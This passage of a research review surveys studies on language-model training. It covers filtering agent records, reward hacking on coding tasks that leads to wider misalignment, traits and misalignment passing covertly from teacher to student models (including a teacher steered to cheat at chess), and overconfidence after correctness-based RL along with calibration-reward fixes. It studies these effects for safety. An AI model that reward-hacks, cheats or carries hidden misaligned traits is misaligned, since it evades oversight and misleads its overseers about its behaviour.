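Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, but writing harmless records from the start reduced leaking by more than a third. Dixit concludes that the prompt to write harmful records affects the whole record, perhaps through word choice or the order of the steps. Gemini and Llama are different models, so a shared origin cannot explain the result.

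The evidence is narrow, because the test for leaking used a single prompt and the fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests. The records also contained no written reasoning, and the filter screened for harmful actions rather than wrong answers.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's study of models that hacked its production coding tasks, also tested filtering. Removing the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that appeared later, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

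*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the link between reward hacking and wider misalignment in an open-source environment. Training in environments without the loophole reduced the misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, in which the model is asked to hack during training so that it is less inclined to hack when nobody asks.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

A trait can also spread through unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a teacher model prompted to love owls. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Preferences also spread through code and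 mathematical reasoning traces. According to Askin and colleagues, students also inherited misalignment from a misaligned teacher's reasoning traces.

This could happen because teacher and student usually start from the same model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the argument for a student that learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how the outputs respond to each parameter. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first training step then points along the average of JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

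Δ · (average of JᵀJΔ) = average of |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. The first step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no closer, whatever the inputs are about. Dropping some of the questions does not alter this, because |JΔ|² cannot be negative for any of them. The proof does not cover a filter that selects among sampled answers, so it makes transfer through correct traces plausible but does not guarantee it.

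The argument holds only if the teacher and student share a starting point, since otherwise J and Δ describe different networks. In the original experiments, the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But Madl found that some traits can pass without a shared starting point. He trained students to match a teacher's word probabilities but left out the name the teacher favoured, and the students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average. The preference spread through words whose internal representations were close to that of the missing name, even between models with different starting points.

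Askin and colleagues tested whether unwanted behaviour can transfer through mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport, then used the fine-tuned model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original.

| Model | Misaligned answers about medicine and sport |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |
| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to everyday questions | 57.6% |
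| Student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers to MATH problems | 25.6% |
| Student matching the teacher's word probabilities on MATH reference solutions | 21.8% |

The solutions in the last row were correct and the teacher had not written them, so a filter on the text would have found nothing to remove. The student could have picked up the trait only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. Some of the rise may instead have come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. Mathematics transmitted far less misalignment than everyday questions did, although the MATH set was more than six times as large.

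Gisler and colleagues tested whether a strict check on content stops a teacher's preference from transferring to its students. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. A judge rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, much as a checker rejects a wrong answer. Students trained on paraphrases from the teacher prompted to love dolphins still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 18 points when the sentences were insults about dolphins. The effect varied a lot between animals. It was 11 points for eagles and about 2 for wolves, and it was not significant for owls.

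### Objections to subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. Using number sequences, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers found that preferences passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

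The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

These results give good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is common in training that updates every parameter. They are weaker evidence about reasoning traces, which contain far more than numbers and can express a habit openly, as in the perfect-labels experiment. Traces that show such a habit would still pass a correctness check, so a model could learn it from them without any hidden signal.

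Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that the effect extends beyond simple preferences. They altered a teacher's internal activations so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained a student on 100,000 number sequences that the teacher generated. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been made to cheat.

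But they used LoRA, so the result does not answer Nief and colleagues' main objection. The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, whereas correctness filtering normally supplies only the tokens the teacher wrote, which can carry much less information. In another of their experiments, a student partly learned an arbitrary numerical function from the probabilities but learned only its output format from the written tokens. But in a third experiment, training on only the written tokens of a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

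A filter on the text may miss such traits, so Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for unwanted behaviour. Askin and colleagues also conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. In their experiments, training with an aligned teacher returned misaligned students to close to their original behaviour.

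## Overconfidence after training on correctness

A model that answers 34 to the pencil question may add that it is 99% sure, or only 50% sure. The checker scores only the 34, so it gives both traces a 1. An answer check doesn't directly reward or penalize confidence, yet after training many models are more confident than their accuracy justifies.

A model's confidence can mean several things. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes, such as "0.9" or "almost certain". Token probability is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. In one variant, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Willingness to abstain is how readily the model declines to answer.

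These measures can disagree. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the token probability of a final answer is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. The model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so it gives that answer a high probability even if the reasoning was weak.

### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. The Brier score is the average of (q − r)², where q is the confidence and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

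Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6.

| Confidence | Correct | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| All ten | 6 of 10 | ECE = 0.15 | Brier score = 0.225 |

If the model had assigned every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would rise to 0.24 because its confidence would no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures only this separation. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.71 in the example and would be 0.5 if every answer had the same confidence.

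An overconfident model's ECE also falls if its accuracy rises while its confidence stays the same. A lower ECE after training therefore does not show that the model's confidence has become a better guide to which of its answers are wrong.

### A reward that pays for guesses

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess scores 0.1 on average under a 0/1 reward, and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a careful derivation, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

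This explains why RLVR discourages abstention, but not why stated confidence should rise, since the reward doesn't depend on it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer an explanation for overconfident token probabilities. They argue that any policy with the highest possible pass rate must put all its probability on a single correct trace. That is too strong, because a policy that spreads its probability over many correct traces also has a pass rate of 1. But in practice RLVR tends to make outputs less varied, and a policy that has learned to write one solution with near certainty may do the same on new questions, where the solution can be wrong.

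### Confidence among the traces that pass

Selection can also shift the confidence that a model sees in training. Take a calibrated model that says 0.9 on half its questions and 0.3 on the rest. Its average confidence is 0.60, and so is its accuracy. Out of 100 questions, it gets 45 right with a confidence of 0.9 and 15 right with a confidence of 0.3. The average confidence among its correct answers is therefore

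(45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3)/60 = 0.75.

This is a derivation, not an experimental result. It is a case of the covariance identity for selected traits, because the covariance between calibrated confidence and correctness equals the variance of the confidence. Here that variance is 0.09, so the shift is 0.09/0.60 = 0.15.

The effect on the model depends on what it learns from the correct traces. If it learns which questions warrant a confidence of 0.3, nothing changes, because the correct answers to those questions still come with a confidence of 0.3. If it learns only to report 0.9 more often, its average confidence rises to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at 0.60. If 0.9 and 0.3 instead reflect a good and a bad method for the same question, imitation also makes the good method more common, so accuracy rises to 0.75 as well and the model stays calibrated.

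There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came close to testing it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on its own correct traces for mathematics and trivia, and also taught it to judge its answers using a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, compared with 0.135 after GRPO on the same data.

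Fine-tuning on correct traces does not always cause overconfidence, but the mix of right and wrong answers in the other part of the training data probably explains much of this result. If the researchers had filtered that part too, every label would have been "Yes". They did not compare filtered with unfiltered traces, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of selection.

In the GRPO run, the model received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether its answer was right and 0 otherwise, so its best strategy was to say "Yes" whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. Its average confidence was 0.01 on a group of trivia answers that were right 44% of the time, and 0.96 on another group that were right 67% of the time. The fine-tuned model's confidence was close to its accuracy, at 0.46 on a group with 44% accuracy and 0.64 on one with 64%.

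In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang (2025) found that expected calibration error rose steadily as models repeatedly revised their outputs using their own feedback. This is at most indirect evidence about correctness filtering, because a model's own feedback is a different signal from an answer check.

### GRPO and random outcomes

GRPO can also distort confidence when a model predicts events that are partly random, such as the results of experiments. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability q that an event will happen. The reward was log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it did not. The average reward is highest when q is the true probability, so a model that maximises it should be calibrated.

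The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All traces in a group predict the same event, so they all face the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the group's predictions lie close to it. If the event happens, raising q slightly improves the reward at a rate of 1/0.7, or 1.43. If it does not happen, raising q costs 1/0.3, or 3.33. The average gain and the average loss cancel:

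0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 0.

The larger penalty for a miss would normally keep the prediction q at 0.7. But it also makes the group's rewards vary more after a miss, and GRPO divides by that variation, so the upward push after a hit and the downward push after a miss are the same size. Because hits are more common, q keeps rising even when it is already too high. For events with a true probability below one half, q keeps falling.

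Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate formula for this bias and tested it in two settings. The first was a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a positive outcome. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells, with rewards based on real CRISPR experiments. The table gives the ECE after training.

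| Method | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO, which estimates the baseline with a second network | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest or highest value available, 0.01 or 0.99. All four methods were about equally accurate at predicting which outcome was more likely, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Limiting the size of each update made no difference.

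The argument does not apply directly to ordinary mathematics training, where each trace has its own label and the reward does not involve a stated probability. Any overconfidence there must come from a different mechanism.

### Changes measured after RLVR

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They define confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response, but a product over a long trace could hardly be that high, so the figures are probably per-token averages.

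Across five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE of these token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, while accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. But the calibration error that Ma and colleagues report for overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities, while it fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The claim that GRPO made the model more overconfident therefore holds for its token probabilities but not for its stated confidence.

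Other studies find that the effect depends on whether the test resembles the training data. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics or on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on mathematics. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence before and after RLVR for the Qwen models.

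| Study | Model and training data | Similar questions | Other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |

ECE fell on questions similar to the training questions largely because accuracy rose. On HotpotQA, the trained model was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. The three figures match because the model expressed near certainty about almost every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On other kinds of question, accuracy barely improved or got worse, so it did not offset the overconfidence.

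### Reasoning models with better calibration

Some reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The main results list identical figures for two of the six models, which may be a copying error, but the pattern holds without them.

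One of the reasoning models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had an expected calibration error of 0.042 on trivia questions, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models' accuracies were within a point of each other, so higher accuracy cannot explain the difference.

Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to the way they explore alternatives and backtrack. When the researchers cut those steps from the distilled model's traces and had it state its confidence again, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 to 0.161, while accuracy hardly changed. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of this kind of reasoning. For GLM-4-32B, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

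This suggests that the content of the trace matters as well as the reward. The RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA wrote only 92 tokens per answer on average, which left little room to consider alternatives. The comparison group also matters, because the reasoning models' counterparts were instruction-tuned. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, so reasoning models can be better calibrated than their instruction-tuned counterparts and still worse calibrated than a base model.

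Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from forcing models to reason for longer. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when they assessed statements about climate science.

### Abstention and unanswerable questions

There is less evidence on abstention, but it suggests that training does harm. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), cited by Damani and colleagues, found that language models struggle to recognise when they should not answer, and that training for reasoning often makes this worse. This is consistent with the incentive to guess that a correctness check creates.

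In the HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A well-calibrated model would be less sure when the evidence is missing, but the RLVR model was nearly certain throughout.

A developer can also impose abstention from outside the model, by accepting only answers above a confidence threshold. This works only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the confidence values are too high overall. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on the half of mathematics answers in which a model was most confident. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 71.2% before training to 92.7% after GRPO. Much of the gain comes from the model getting better at mathematics, but in a single-run comparison AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates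 correct answers from wrong ones, also rose from 0.64 to 0.82. Correctness training therefore does not always destroy the ranking, although it seemed to on HotpotQA.

### RLCR: paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts the squared error from the usual reward:

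reward = r − (q − r)².

The table gives the reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model always does best by reporting its actual probability of being correct. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, with no trade-off between accuracy and calibration at the optimum.

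Both parts of the reward are necessary. A reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Even with both parts, a logarithmic penalty could favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, given with confidence 0.6, would average −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Squared error avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1.

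RLCR teaches a model to mark its guesses with low confidence, but not to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.01 if the model reports a confidence of 0.1, which is more than the 0 it would get for declining to answer.

On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%. On other kinds of question, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR, which is a large improvement but leaves the model far from calibrated. After training on mathematics, RLCR's ECE on similar problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 72.7%.

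Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were correct, had a similar ECE of 0.07, but it requires running a second large model.

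### The cost in accuracy

Later studies found that RLCR can lower accuracy noticeably. Ma and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. If a model is overconfident and its more confident traces are more often correct, an update that favours those traces raises accuracy but makes the overconfidence worse. An update that lowers confidence also lowers accuracy. This is compatible with the result that the two goals agree at the optimum, because the conflict arises during training, before the optimum is reached.

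Another possible reason comes from the RLCR formula. At a fixed stated confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one. On a hard question where the model honestly states a confidence of 0.05, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would correct for this if all traces stated the same confidence, but it would not in general.

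DCPO, which Ma and colleagues published in March 2026, trains correctness and calibration separately. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the tokens of the stated confidence receive one based only on calibration. The target for the confidence is a mixture of the trace's own correctness label and the group's average accuracy, which is less noisy than a single label.

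The confidence reward is the negative absolute error, so a model can sometimes earn more by misstating its confidence. Suppose the mixture gives both parts equal weight, p is 0.7 and the model cannot tell correct traces from wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for correct traces and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the single confidence that earns the highest average reward is 0.85, which is higher than p. The paper's proof of calibration assumes a scoring rule without this flaw. In practice, DCPO still reduced ECE to 0.128 over the five mathematics benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

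CREDO, a method published by Fan and colleagues in September 2026, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. It measures the model's confidence as the probability of the first relative to the second. This avoids confidence scores written as numbers, which tend to cluster on a few values. Because the relative probability is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can reduce its squared error directly instead of through a reward. CREDO also gives more weight to traces whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence.

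Without that weighting, CREDO's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% in programming. A simpler method achieves much of the calibration gain in mathematics. A separate output trained to predict correctness, attached to a model trained with ordinary GRPO, had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO.

**RL-ARC** (Lee and Lee, October 2026) has the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. It subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward if the answer is correct but the two confidences differ, or if the answer is wrong and confidence in the reasoning is high.

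Nothing checks the reasoning, so a trace like number 4 in the pencil example gets the highest reward when the model states full confidence in both its faulty working and its answer. The extra penalties also push the best confidence in the answer below the true probability. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5 and p is 0.6, the best confidence is about 0.54. This bias towards underconfidence may help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of rewards that favour under- or overconfidence, and finds that models trained on them tend to develop the corresponding bias.

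The table compares accuracy and ECE on mathematics. The figures for CREDO and its baselines come from a single training run.

| Study and model | Correctness reward only | RLCR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | DCPO: 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 71.7%, 0.17 | 68.2%, 0.17 | CREDO: 75.3%, 0.09 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | RL-ARC: 56.5%, 0.18 |
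| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | RL-ARC: 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | RL-ARC: 56.7%, 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points in these comparisons. In its developers' own tests, the reduction was 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. The first row understates the reduction, because asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%. Compared with 60.4%, RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points lower and DCPO's was still no lower. RL-ARC lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

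Each new method did best in its own developers' tests, but other researchers do not always get the same results. When Fan and colleagues ran DCPO, it matched GRPO's accuracy but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.222, worse than GRPO's 0.174. They used a different set of benchmarks and different prompts from DCPO's developers, so DCPO's advantage may depend on the test setup.
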